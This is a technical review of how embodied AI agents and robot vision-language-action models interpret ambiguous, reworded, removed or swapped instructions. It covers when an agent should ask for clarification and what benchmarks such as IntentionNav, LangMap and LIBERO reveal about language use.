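Suppose an agent hears "The room feels stuffy" and must decide what to do. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to the fan being the intended target, 0.3 to the window and 0.2 to the air purifier. Success earns a reward of 1, and a wrong action carries a penalty of 0.5. Asking a question carries a penalty of 0.1 and always identifies the right target, while looking around the apartment carries a penalty of 0.05.

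| What the agent does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Turns on the fan at once | 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Asks, then acts | 1 − 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Looks, finds no fan, opens the window | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Looks, finds no fan, asks, then acts | 1 − 0.05 − 0.1 | 0.85 |
| Looks, finds only one candidate, acts | 1 − 0.05 | 0.95 |

In the stuffy room, asking is far better than acting at once. *Value of Information* (2026) defines the net value of a question as the expected value of acting after the answer, minus the value of acting now, minus a penalty for asking. Here that is 1 − 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.65. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people weigh a similar quantity, expected regret, which is how much worse the best available action is than the best action under full information. Here it is 0.75.

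Acting becomes the better choice once the top candidate is likely enough. If that candidate has probability $p$, a wrong action costs $c_w$ and a question costs $c_q$, the agent should act when

$$p - c_w(1 - p) > 1 - c_q \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1 - \frac{c_q}{1 + c_w}$$

With the costs above, the threshold is 1 − 0.1/1.5, or about 0.93. If mistakes cost nothing, it only falls to 0.90, because a wrong action still forfeits the reward. The price of the question matters more. At 0.8, the threshold falls to about 0.47 and the agent should go straight to the fan. (Some robot systems set their threshold by conformal prediction, which uses errors on past examples instead of costs.)

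Real questions often leave some doubt about the goal. Suppose the agent can only ask yes-or-no questions. "Do you want the fan on?" is equally likely to get a yes or a no, so it yields 1 bit of information, the most such a question can. "Do you want the window open?" yields 0.88 bits. Both questions raise the chance of acting correctly from 0.5 to 0.8, so they are equally useful despite this difference. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, arguing that the amount of information in an answer is a poor guide to how much it helps with the task.

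Their method estimates the expected reward with and without a question, and asks only if the gain exceeds the penalty for asking. On household planning tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did around 6% better than an agent that always asked.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also consider users who correct a mistake after the fact. Suppose the agent turns on the fan, the person replies "no, the window", and the only loss is 0.1 for the inconvenience. Acting at once is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, slightly more than asking. This may often be the right policy in a home, where switching off a fan takes a second. A navigation benchmark that ends the episode when the agent stops leaves no chance for correction, so asking looks more valuable than it would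 be in practice.

### What looking can settle and what only the speaker can

In the third row of the table, the agent has searched the apartment and found no fan, so the fan's probability drops to zero. If this result was equally likely whether the person wanted the window or the purifier, those two keep their 3:2 ratio, at 0.6 and 0.4. Acting is now a better bet but still well short of the threshold, so the agent should ask. In this case it would have done better to ask at the start, for 0.90 instead of 0.85.

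Looking first pays off if it's likely enough to make the question unnecessary. Let $r$ be the chance that a look leaves exactly one candidate, and suppose that the agent asks if more than one remains. Its expected value is

$$r \times 1 + (1 - r) \times 0.9 - 0.05 = 0.85 + 0.1r$$

This exceeds 0.90 only if $r$ is above one half.

Whether a robot can work out the goal by looking depends on what is uncertain. In *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues (2026) sent a four-legged robot to "locate the barrel with the hazardous content". They distinguish semantic uncertainty (what counts as a hazard), metric uncertainty (where the barrels are) and functional uncertainty (what the robot must move to see them). The robot found three candidates and ruled one out after inspecting it. The other two were barrels under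 tarps, so it pulled off the tarps, read the signs and found the one with dangerous chemicals. It didn't need to ask anyone, because the researchers assumed that it could see everything it needed to know from the right place, after moving something if necessary.

That assumption is reasonable for hazards, since a warning sign means the same to everyone, but it fails for the window and the purifier. The agent can check that the window opens and that the purifier has a filter, but if both work, inspecting the apartment won't settle which one the person prefers. Hay fever tablets on the table would be a clue that favors the purifier, but the person might want fresh air anyway.

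People's actions can also reveal part of a preference, so the robot has less to ask. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who wants "a quick Italian dinner" and starts boiling water. The robot fetches pasta, and the person adds it to the pot. The available ingredients still allow several pasta dishes, so the robot asks whether the sauce should be red or white.

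Sometimes the agent can help without knowing exactly which goal the person has. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' puzzles, a person asks the assistant to unlock a red door when there are two. One door leads to both the blue gem and the green gem, so the assistant unlocks it, which helps whichever of those gems the person wants.

### Three ways to make such a request scorable

Each benchmark episode needs a success rule, which is hard to write when the request is underspecified. Suppose 100 apartments each contain a fan, a window that opens and a purifier, and the designer picks a hidden target in each with the same 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 probabilities. If the agent can't ask and finds no other clues, its best strategy is to choose the fan every time, which succeeds about 50% of the time. A perfect agent would therefore look mediocre, and a worse agent could beat it by luck on a small test.

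The goal-specification function suggests three ways out, since the designer can change $S^*$, $s_0$ or $\phi$.

Changing $S^*$ means accepting every outcome that fits the instruction, so that $S^*$ expands to equal $W$. The answer key in demand-driven navigation does this. In the stuffy room, the fan, the window and the purifier would all score 1, and the agent would have no reason to ask for clarification.

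The designer can change $s_0$ by choosing a scene where only one outcome fits, such as an apartment with a purifier, no fan and a sealed window, so that $W$ shrinks to equal $S^*$. IntentionNav's unique-target rule takes this approach, which depends on people agreeing that nothing else fits. If 10% of episodes have two equally good answers but only one is accepted, even a perfect agent will succeed in only 95% of episodes on average.

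Changing $\phi$ keeps the target hidden but lets the agent get more information about it. The agent starts with the same incomplete instruction and can question a person or, more often, a simulated user with access to $S^*$.

These changes determine which abilities a benchmark tests:

| Way of scoring | Inferring what was meant | Choosing among candidates that fit | Exploring in order to find out |
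|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every outcome that fits | Yes, but only what would meet the need | No, any of them will do | Only to find one of them |
| Use a scene where only one fits | Yes | Only by eliminating what is absent or unusable | Yes, because the contents of the scene decide the answer |
| Hide the target and allow questions | Only if the request leaves the goal unnamed | Yes, mainly by asking | Yes, to find the candidates and decide what to ask |

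An agent can do well under one scoring rule and badly under another with the same understanding of language. An agent that knows many remedies for stuffy air but never checks which one the speaker wants would do well if the scorer accepted any of them. If the scorer accepted only a hidden target, the agent would be right half the time.

Allowing questions tests the widest range of abilities, but it makes the score depend on the penalty for asking. If there is no penalty and the answers always make the goal clear, an agent can ask in every episode and never has to judge whether it already knows enough. If the penalty is 0.8, the best agent in the stuffy room example never asks. To measure that judgment, a designer needs a penalty between these two and a mix of requests in which some are clear enough to act on at once.

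## Experiments that express the same goal in different ways

Two tests of synonyms in *GOAT-Bench* (2024) show how a comparison of wordings can point the wrong way when the targets change too.

Researchers tested Modular GOAT, an agent that keeps a map of the objects it has seen, in two ways. In the first test, they gave it goals from a separate set of categories, whose names are near-synonyms of names from training. It succeeded on 33.8% of these goals, compared with 26.3% for familiar names, probably because the separate set contained objects that were easier to find. In the second test, they kept the familiar goals and replaced only the words. Success fell, and it fell further for Modular GOAT than for two other agents, because its object detector didn't recognize the less common words. The second result is more trustworthy because only the words differed. Most studies of goal wording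 fall somewhere between these two designs.

### Four phrasings of a hidden target

IntentionNav, from May 2026, comes close to the tighter design for implicit requests. Qian and colleagues generated 17,624 candidate requests and kept 500, which cover 176 simulated indoor scenes and 64 categories of hidden target. Each request is phrased in four ways: formal, natural (everyday speech), casual (a few words) and emotional (the speaker's feelings first). All four versions have the same scene, target and starting point, so the 2,000 instructions allow a direct comparison of phrasing.

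Every run used the same agent apart from its vision-language model (VLM). At each step, the VLM predicts what the target is and which way to go, an object detector searches for it in the camera image, and a planner picks the next point to walk to. The episode ends when the agent has enough evidence to stop, or after 30 steps. Qian and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on all 2,000 instructions.

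Each episode is scored on four measures. The straight-line distance between the agent and the target at step $t$ is $d_t$, and the last step is $\tau$.

| Measure | Condition | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.6-Plus | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target identified | The agent names the right category or a listed synonym | 50.4% | 44.1% | 50.4% | 48.3% |
| Neighborhood reached | $d_t \le 2$ m at any step | 69.1% | 68.1% | 69.0% | 68.7% |
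| Success | $d_\tau \le 2$ m | 24.9% | 24.1% | 25.7% | 24.9% |
| Grounded success | $d_\tau \le 1$ m and the target is in the final image | 5.1% | 4.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

The choice of VLM had little effect on the success rate. Qwen3.6-Plus identified the target 6.3 percentage points less often than GPT-5.4 but succeeded only 0.8 points less often.

An agent can pass a later one of the four measures without passing an earlier one. Agents came within 2 m of the target in 68.7% of episodes but identified it in only 48.3%, so in at least 20.4% of episodes they got close without identifying it. Some of these agents may have understood which object was meant but used a word missing from the synonym list. Others probably got close by accident. Distance is measured in a straight line, so an agent on the far side of a wall can count as near. Successful agents walked 24 m on average, and in open space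 a straight walk of that length passes within 2 m of everything in an area of nearly 110 square meters. Getting within 2 m is therefore weak evidence that an agent understood the request. Running the same agent with no request would show how much of the 68.7% is luck.

Ending the episode in the right place was much harder. In 64% of the episodes in which an agent came within 2 m of the target, it finished somewhere else. Even when an agent finished within 1 m, the target was in its final image less than half the time.

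### Telling the agent what to look for

Qian and colleagues then gave one model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the name of the target category instead of the request, and compared its results with those on the formal phrasing. The scenes, starting points, detector, map and stopping rule stayed the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of hiding the target's name.

| Measure | Formal request | Target named |
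|---|---|---|
| Neighborhood reached | 70.6% | 77.6% |
| Success | 28.0% | 44.8% |
| Grounded success | 6.6% | 12.4% |

Naming the target raised success by 16.8 points, so the agent did have trouble working out what the speaker wanted. But the failure rate only fell from 72.0% to 55.2%, leaving more than three quarters of the failures. Most of this agent's failures in IntentionNav would also occur in ordinary object-goal navigation.

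The name affected whether the agent stayed near the target more than whether it got there. With the name, the share of episodes in which the agent came near the target rose by 7 percentage points. Among those episodes, the share that ended near the target rose from 40% to 58%. That makes sense if an agent that is unsure of the target tends to walk past it.

A rough calculation is consistent with this explanation. Across all four phrasings, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite identified the target in 50.4% of episodes. If it succeeded in 44.8% of those, as it did when told the name, and in none of the others, its success rate would be 0.504 × 0.448, or 22.6%. The actual rate was 25.7%, and the difference of about 3 points could come from lucky stops and correct guesses that weren't on the synonym list.

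### Phrasing and type of cue

Phrasing made little difference to the mean success rate, which was 26.7% for formal requests, 24.9% for emotional ones, 24.3% for natural ones and 23.9% for casual ones. Because the episodes are otherwise identical, this is good evidence that these models are robust to changes of tone.

Results for individual requests were less stable. GPT-5.4 succeeded under all four phrasings for only 5.6% of requests, Qwen3.6-Plus for 7.0% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite for 9.6%. A perfectly consistent agent with the same average success would have scored around 25%. The wording may not be the cause, because each model attempted each phrasing only once and might also get different results from two attempts at the same sentence. Qian and colleagues would need to run each phrasing several times to separate the two explanations.

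They also sorted the requests by the kind of cue that points to the target.

| Cue | What points to the target | Requests | Neighborhood reached | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event script | An activity or event | 202 | Not broken out | 28.7% |
| Inner state | The speaker's desire, emotion or bodily state | 167 | Not broken out | 25.1% |
| Physical state | A condition of the surroundings | 72 | 56.7% | 19.2% |
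| Affordance | What the target does or looks like | 59 | 80.9% | 18.5% |

The gap between the best and worst cues is 10.2 points, while the gap between the best and worst phrasings is 2.8. Qian and colleagues conclude that the type of inference matters more than sentence style. "The room feels stuffy" belongs to one of the two harder groups because it describes a condition of the surroundings.

They may be right, but the match is much looser here. Each request has only one kind of cue, so the four groups have different targets in different rooms. With just 59 affordance requests, a few awkward targets could account for part of the gap. A tighter test would write all four cues for the same fan:

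- "I'm about to exercise in here" (event script)
- "I'm too hot" (inner state)
- "The room feels stuffy" (physical state)
- "I need something that moves air" (affordance)

The two hardest cues seem to cause different problems. Agents came near affordance targets in 80.9% of episodes but usually failed to finish there. With physical-state requests, they often never came near the target. Qian and colleagues suggest that agents had trouble working out what to look for and where, but those targets may just have been harder to reach.

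Another limit of IntentionNav is that it makes almost no use of evidence about a particular speaker, which the Bayesian account relies on, because it accepts a single target and allows no questions. All the results also come from one agent design. A better stopping rule could change the gap between reaching the neighborhood and succeeding, even if language understanding stayed the same. Stronger VLMs have also come out since.

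### Any armchair or one armchair

LangMap's instructions name the object and vary in how narrowly they identify it. Miao and colleagues tested several agents on the benchmark's four goal levels. MTU3D builds a 3D map from color and depth images, while Uni-NaVid converts images from a single color camera directly into movements. Miao and colleagues built PlaNaVid by adding a memory and a planner to Uni-NaVid.

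| Goal | MTU3D | Uni-NaVid | PlaNaVid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any object of the category | 31.4% | 33.8% | 35.8% |
| One in a given type of room | 32.5% | 33.2% | 34.7% |
| One in a particular room | 33.6% | 30.1% | 31.1% |
| One particular object, short description | 23.8% | 26.2% | 27.8% |
| One particular object, longer description | 28.7% | 28.8% | 29.6% |

Success is about 8 points lower when the agent must find one particular object than when any object of the category counts. Miao and colleagues kept the distance to the nearest valid target similar across levels, but more specific goals have fewer valid targets. An agent looking for any armchair has several chances to find one. The drop therefore reflects both the difficulty of understanding a more detailed description and that of finding a rarer object.

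The last two rows are a closer match because both descriptions refer to the same objects. The short descriptions average 5.3 words and the longer ones 15.9. The extra detail raised success by 1.8 to 4.9 points for the agents in the table. Two weaker agents, which succeeded in around 10% of episodes, did slightly worse with the longer descriptions.

Miao and colleagues also categorized PlaNaVid's failures in episodes that chain five goals. When any object of the category would do, in 75.7% of failures the agent found a target but didn't stop successfully. When the goal was one particular object, the most common failure (48.9%) was never finding it, while stopping at the wrong object or in the wrong room accounted for 19.7%. Telling the right object from similar ones was therefore a smaller problem than search, although the two can overlap, because an agent that settles for the first armchair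 it sees also stops looking for the right one.

In LangNavBench, Raychaudhuri and colleagues labeled each description for eight cues, such as color, size, material and what the object rests on. Their agent, MLFM, succeeded on 37.9% of goals with no such cue, 38.5% of those with a color, 64.4% of those with a material and 27.3% of those that said what the object rests on ("the potted plant on the console table"). These differences are hard to interpret, because the cues occur with different objects and the more detailed descriptions usually have fewer valid targets.

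Some of the groups also seem to be tiny. Every published score for descriptions of an object's state, such as "illuminated makeup mirror", is a multiple of one seventh, so there may have been only seven of these descriptions. Raychaudhuri and colleagues raised MLFM's score on this cue from 14.3% to 42.8% by swapping its object detector, which could mean two more successes. The descriptions stayed the same, so any real improvement came from the new detector.

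In 2024, *GOAT-Bench* compared goals given as a category name, a description or a photograph, formats that differ more from one another. Modular GOAT did best of three agents on category names, at 29.4% against 25.8% and 25.7%. On photographs, the agent with a separately trained policy for each format beat it by about 15 points. The format and object were drawn at random in the test episodes, so the formats don't share the same targets, and many of the descriptions were faulty. But all three agents faced the same mix of goals, so the change in ranking still shows that a good score with one goal format doesn't guarantee a good score with another.

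### Leaving out parts of a route

Route instructions allow a cleaner test of missing information because researchers can delete steps without changing the destination. In *ULN*, Feng, Fu and colleagues (2022) did this with long instructions from Room-to-Room. Annotators first removed redundant details, then one or two steps, and finally the whole route. One original instruction leads the agent down some stairs, into a room with a green table, past a television and to a bathroom door. Its shortest version mentions only the bathroom door and the room with the green table next to it.

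Feng and colleagues had people follow the instructions through the same building scans, and also tested VLN BERT, a strong agent at the time.

| Instruction | People | VLN BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86% | Not tested on this set |
| Redundant details removed | 82% | 50.8% |
| One or two steps also removed | 82% | 44.1% |
| Destination only | 75% | 32.7% |

Between the second row and the last, people lost 7 points and the agent lost 18. The destination-only instructions evidently contained enough information for most routes. People made up for the missing steps partly by exploring, since their SPL fell from 68 to 58. Sixty-eight percent of them judged the destination-only instruction more practical than the original.

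Part of VLN BERT's drop in success on destination-only instructions came from its training. When Feng and colleagues trained it on only the last sentence of each Room-to-Room instruction, its success on destination-only instructions rose to 36.5%, but its success on full instructions in the ordinary Room-to-Room test fell from 61.4% to 53.8%. An agent can therefore do worse on a short instruction both because information is missing and because it was not trained on similar instructions.

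More recent evidence on routes is only correlational. *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) compared 100 failed and 100 successful episodes from StreamVLN, a VLM-based navigation agent. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each received every instruction with ten images from the correct route, and assessed whether the wording left the path or the stopping place unclear. On average, they rated the path unclear in 48.3% of failed episodes and 22.7% of successful ones. For the stopping place, the difference was 17.7 percentage points.

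Since StreamVLN succeeds in about 57% of episodes overall, these figures imply that it fails in about 62% of episodes where the path is unclear and 34% where it is clear. Wang and colleagues write that ambiguity "directly increases the likelihood of navigation failure". Their comparison can't establish that, because they didn't change any instructions. A long route through similar-looking rooms is hard to describe and to walk, so it could cause both the ambiguity and the failure.

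The paper's evidence about vision is stronger. A separate test kept the instructions and episodes the same and altered only the camera images. Motion blur cut StreamVLN's success rate from 57.0% to 35.3%.

### Household tasks with movement taken care of

Problems with movement and vision can also hide the effect of wording. If an agent succeeds in 45% of episodes when it knows the target, understanding 20% fewer requests lowers its overall success by just 9 points.

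LangR, a benchmark of household rearrangement tasks, reduces this problem. The agent chooses actions such as "pick apple" or "navigate to the table", and the simulator carries them out. Four of LangR's test sets, each with 100 instructions, vary the wording. In *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), Singhi, Bialas and colleagues trained a small VLM to reason in words before each action, then added a verifier, a second model trained to pick the best of 16 proposed actions. The table compares both versions with LLaRP, an older agent.

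| Test set | LLaRP | Reasoning model | With verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| Irrelevant text added | 32% | 85% | 92% |
| Referring expressions | 26% | 59% | 62% |
| Context | 34% | 50% | 52% |

Simple rephrasing is close to solved, and irrelevant text has become much less of a problem. The agents still do far worse when they must work out which object the instruction refers to, as with "a yellow curved fruit" for a banana. The name of the last set suggests that its instructions identify the object through context, and even the best agent fails on nearly half of them. Because the simulator handles movement, these gaps probably reflect language more directly than those in IntentionNav. The comparison is imperfect because Singhi and colleagues give no score for plain versions of the same instructions.

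EmbodiedBench, a suite of 1,128 tasks, also groups household instructions by type. Its two higher-level environments, EB-Habitat and EB-ALFRED, each have six subsets of 50 episodes. *EmbodiExp* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on both, with and without notes from earlier tasks. The notes describe how to achieve a subgoal, when the method applies and how to check that it worked.

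| Subset | EB-Habitat, no notes | EB-Habitat, with notes | EB-ALFRED, no notes | EB-ALFRED, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 90% | 94% | 60% | 76% |
| Common sense | 36% | 66% | 58% | 68% |
| Complex instructions | 48% | 68% | 58% | 74% |
| Visual appearance | 52% | 72% | 42% | 56% |
| Spatial | 34% | 38% | 48% | 60% |
| Long horizon | 40% | 70% | 62% | 76% |

In EB-Habitat without notes, the model scores 54 points lower on the common-sense subset than on the base subset. In the same comparison on EB-ALFRED, the same model's gap is 2 points, or one episode out of 50, so the 54-point gap can't be a general measure of how well it handles common-sense requests. Gu and colleagues treat the subsets as tests of different capabilities and don't describe them as rewordings of the same tasks, so the tasks themselves may differ in difficulty.

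The notes raised common-sense success in EB-Habitat from 36% to 66% without any change to the model or the instructions. Because the notes are mostly about carrying out subgoals, at least some of the original failures probably happened in execution. In one episode, for example, the agent without notes kept attempting a pickup that the simulator didn't allow.

The answer key can also make indirect wording look harder than it is. Singhi and colleagues describe an ALFRED task in which the agent must move a book to "the large comfortable lounging spot". The agent looks for an armchair, and the verifier rejects this because the intended object is the sofa. Singhi and colleagues call the agent's choice a subtle mistake, but many people would accept the armchair.

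### Where the studies agree

Changing the style of a request affects an agent's performance much less than changing the information in it. Recent agents did only slightly worse when IntentionNav altered the tone of requests or LangR rephrased instructions. Performance fell more when the instruction no longer named the target or described the route. GOAT-Bench is a partial exception because synonyms and paraphrases did hurt its agents, but those agents relied on older components that handled unfamiliar words badly.

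Better information about the goal also seems to help most at the end of the search. The naming test in IntentionNav is one sign of this. Wang and colleagues found another with their agent StereoNav, which receives a route instruction and a red dot on its camera images marking the target's location. When they misplaced that location by an average of 2.0 m, success fell from 72.8% to 50.6%, but the share of episodes in which the agent came near the target at some point fell only from 76.6% to 71.5%. LangMap fits this pattern less well. PlaNaVid came near the target much less often when the goal was one particular object (36.7%) than when it was any object of the category (69.9%), though this may be because there were fewer valid targets.

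In the navigation studies, most failures remain even when the goal is explicit. The agent in IntentionNav failed in 55.2% of episodes when it knew the target category, and the best agent in LangMap failed in 64.2% when any object of the category was acceptable. A success rate of 25% on implicit requests is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent understands them, unless the same agent has also attempted the same episodes with the target named. For IntentionNav, that control takes 500 extra episodes per model, a quarter of the number in the main test.

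## Experiments that remove or swap the instruction

Rewording an instruction tests an agent's understanding only if the agent uses the instruction. An agent that ignores the instruction would do equally well with any paraphrase, so it would appear robust to rewording. Researchers check for this by removing the instruction or replacing it with one for another task. Most of these experiments use robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models (VLAs), and most use one benchmark, LIBERO.

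### What LIBERO leaves for the instruction to decide

LIBERO (2023) has four main suites of ten tasks each, in which a simulated arm follows instructions such as "pick up the alphabet soup". Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, call it the most widely adopted benchmark for VLAs, most of which succeed in over 95% of episodes. They object that the test tasks have the same instructions, objects, surroundings and success rules as the training tasks, and that only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see.

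A robot in such a benchmark may be able to tell from the camera image alone what it is supposed to do. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, give an upper limit on how much the instruction can then matter. Write $\ell$ for the instruction, $v$ for the image and $a$ for the action:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side measures how much the instruction and the action reveal about each other beyond what the image shows. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is given only the image. If ten tasks are equally common in one scene, that uncertainty is $\log_2 10$, about 3.3 bits. If each scene always comes with the same task, the uncertainty is zero, and a model that learns by imitating demonstrations gains nothing from reading the instruction. Lian and colleagues call this information collapse.

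They measured its effect by training a VLA on all four suites without ever showing it an instruction.

| Suite | What distinguishes its ten tasks | Success, trained with instructions | Success, trained without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Only the goal, because all ten share one scene | 97.4% | 9.8% |
| Object | The target, which always has its own arrangement of other objects around it | 98.8% | 99.6% |
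| Spatial | Where the objects start, because the goal is always the same | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Long | A series of steps, with a different scene for each task | 92.0% | 86.0% |

A model that never receives instructions averages 71.4% across LIBERO, compared with 96.5% for one trained normally. Nearly all of the difference comes from LIBERO-Goal, where the model without instructions scores 9.8%, about what a skilled robot would score by choosing among the ten tasks at random.

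Lian and colleagues got a similar result on 24 tabletop tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa, where the success rate was 44.6% without instructions and 47.8% with them. But the shortcut depends on familiar scenes. When they trained a model without language on recordings of real robots and tested it in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different, it succeeded in almost no episodes, while a comparable model with instructions succeeded in 55.2%.

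### Blank, scrambled and replaced instructions

VLAs normally do receive instructions in training, so they could have learned to use them even where the image is enough. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) investigated this after testing ten VLAs under seven kinds of change, including new camera angles, lighting and object positions. Rewriting the instructions lowered success by an average of 25.3 percentage points, the second smallest drop of the seven. A new camera angle lowered one model's success rate from 95.2% to 4.3%. The relatively small drop from rewriting instructions could mean either that the models understood language unusually well or that they made little use of it.

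Fei and colleagues then gave the models blank instructions. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of the open-source model OpenVLA, still succeeded nearly as often on LIBERO-Object. They also changed the target in both the instruction and the success rule to another object in the same scene, so that "pick up the alphabet soup" became "pick up the tomato sauce". Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task.

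Accounts of the blank-instruction test disagree about which suite lost the most. Fei and colleagues write that performance fell significantly only on LIBERO-Long, and suggest that longer tasks need more guidance. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites the same test as showing that OpenVLA-OFT lost most of its success on LIBERO-Goal. Xie and Alanwar are probably right about LIBERO-Goal. Its ten tasks share one scene, so a robot with no instruction can't tell which one to do and should succeed about one time in ten. Performance on LIBERO-Long may well have fallen too, since removing language from a model trained with it can do more harm than never providing it.

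Fei and colleagues conclude that VLAs "tend to ignore language instructions completely", which is too strong for the ten models as a group. Rewriting the instructions lowered the original OpenVLA's score by 49.7 points, but it would not have affected a model that ignored them.

Averaging over suites also hides how much wording matters in suites where the model needs the instruction. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewrote instructions in several ways, with examples from LIBERO-Goal. π0 succeeded in 91.4% of episodes after simple substitutions, such as "move" for "put", but in only 7.4% with indirect descriptions, such as calling a wine bottle a "sealed container typically used for pouring grape-based drinks". The success rate of π0.5, a newer model in the same family, fell from 95.0% to 30.4%. Fei and colleagues had found that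 similar rewrites barely affected OpenVLA-OFT, but their tests included suites where a model could succeed using the image alone.

Zhou and colleagues reported the largest drop with their benchmark LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the instruction, the task or the surroundings. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 exceed 90% success on the original LIBERO, but fell to as low as 0.0% when the objects' positions or the task changed.

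Much of the 0.0% result concerns vision, although it is often quoted as evidence that VLAs ignore language. When Zhou and colleagues put alphabet soup where the salad dressing used to be, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the salad dressing altogether, the gripper closed on empty air in the same spot. In both cases the model failed to respond to the scene, which could happen even if it processed the whole instruction. Results also differed between models. With objects moved in LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of episodes, while the other two succeeded in none.

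In one demonstration, they replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx", and the arm still went for the salad dressing. The task is from LIBERO-Object, where the arrangement of objects already shows which task is meant, so the demonstration can't show what the model would do in a scene where it needed the instruction to identify the task.

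### Giving the robot another task's instruction

Removing the instruction tests whether a robot can manage without language, and swapping it tests whether the robot follows the words or the scene when they disagree. In September 2026, Xie and Alanwar ran the most informative version of this test. They borrowed instruction swapping from LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that gives counterfactual instructions in familiar layouts, and added a comparison between suites.

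They started each episode from one task's normal starting state but gave the robot the instruction for another task that was possible in the same scene. In LIBERO-Goal, for instance, the robot could be told to turn on the stove in an episode set up for moving the wine bottle. They then checked the goal predicates of every task in the suite to see whether the robot had done the instructed task, the task the episode was set up for, or neither. A plain success rate would have counted both of the last two outcomes as failures.

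They also degraded the instructions in steps, from the original sentence down to gibberish and an empty string. They ran 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT and 5,400 with π0.5. The table shows how often each model did the instructed task in LIBERO-Goal.

| Instruction | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 97% | 97% |
| Paraphrase | 97% | 96% |
| Content words only | 74% | 82% |
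| Some words dropped | 67% | 77% |
| Gibberish or empty | 10–13% | 7–12% |

Both models clearly use the instruction here. Without a readable instruction, OpenVLA-OFT carried out one default task, such as turning on the stove, and the successes in the last row came only when that happened to be the task requested.

The same design did the opposite in LIBERO-Object. OpenVLA-OFT did the scene's own task in 97–100% of swapped episodes and the instructed one in 0–1%, even when the original, undamaged sentence named another visible object. Xie and Alanwar had used a separately trained copy of the model for each suite, so they repeated the test with a single copy trained on all four. With the same weights, the model followed 98% of swapped instructions in LIBERO-Goal and none in LIBERO-Object.

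π0.5 gave more mixed results in LIBERO-Object. In episodes with swapped instructions, it did the instructed task 28% of the time, the scene's task 30% and neither 42%. It still responded somewhat to the instruction, but the conflict between instruction and scene often kept it from completing either task. Making the instructions unreadable removed that conflict but didn't fully restore performance, as this comparison of success rates shows.

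| Model | Object | Spatial |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one copy per suite | 97–100% | 61–64% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one copy for all suites | 100% | 82–86% |
| π0.5 | 62–72% | 76–79% |

The layout identifies the task in both suites, so a robot that relied only on the scene would have scored close to 100% throughout. Some models scored lower, which means they used the instruction even where they didn't need it. On LIBERO-Spatial, OpenVLA-OFT's loss was concentrated in particular tasks, which it stopped doing altogether while it kept doing the others.

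### The painted tag

Xie and Alanwar propose that a model relies on the instruction in proportion to how much information it adds to the image. The order of the suites and Lian and colleagues' information bound both fit this explanation. But the suites also differ in objects, scenes and movements, and three is a small sample for a correlation. A causal test would vary how well the image predicts the task and keep everything else fixed.

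One experiment was meant to test whether predictability alone determines what a model uses. OpenVLA was fine-tuned twice on the LIBERO-Goal demonstrations, once with a colored square painted in the corner of every training image and once without. Each of the ten tasks had its own color, so the image with the square identified the task in every frame, as it does in LIBERO-Object. If predictability alone does determine what a model uses, the model trained with squares should have followed the color and ignored the words.

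The model trained with colored squares learned almost nothing from them, even though the color always matched the task in training. When the square indicated one task and the instruction another, the model followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a model trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable and the square was the only clue, it did the task matching the color in 7–8% of episodes. The model trained without squares, which had no reason to connect colors with tasks, did so in 3–6%. Removing the square or changing its color made a difference of at most 5 points.

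Xie and Alanwar think OpenVLA's earlier training already let it tell the ten tasks apart by their instructions, leaving little error for the square to reduce. They suggest that in LIBERO-Object the model relies on the layout instead because its vision component already represents it. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after the prediction failed, and the experiment doesn't rule out simpler ones. A small square may be harder to learn from than a whole arrangement of objects, or 15,005 steps of a lightweight fine-tuning method may have been too few.

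Despite this failure, there is little doubt that OpenVLA-OFT ignores the instruction in LIBERO-Object, because swapping the instruction while keeping the scene fixed is a controlled experiment. Why it does so is less certain. A model may ignore the instruction only if it can predict the target from the image, but the painted square shows that this isn't sufficient. A better test might be to shuffle the layouts in LIBERO-Object during training, so that they no longer reveal the target, and check whether the model starts to follow the instruction.

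### Following the words without finding the object

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) describes a failure in which the robot relies too much on the instruction. The researchers tested six VLAs on five LIBERO-Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed, which shows what the robot was aiming for even if the grasp failed.

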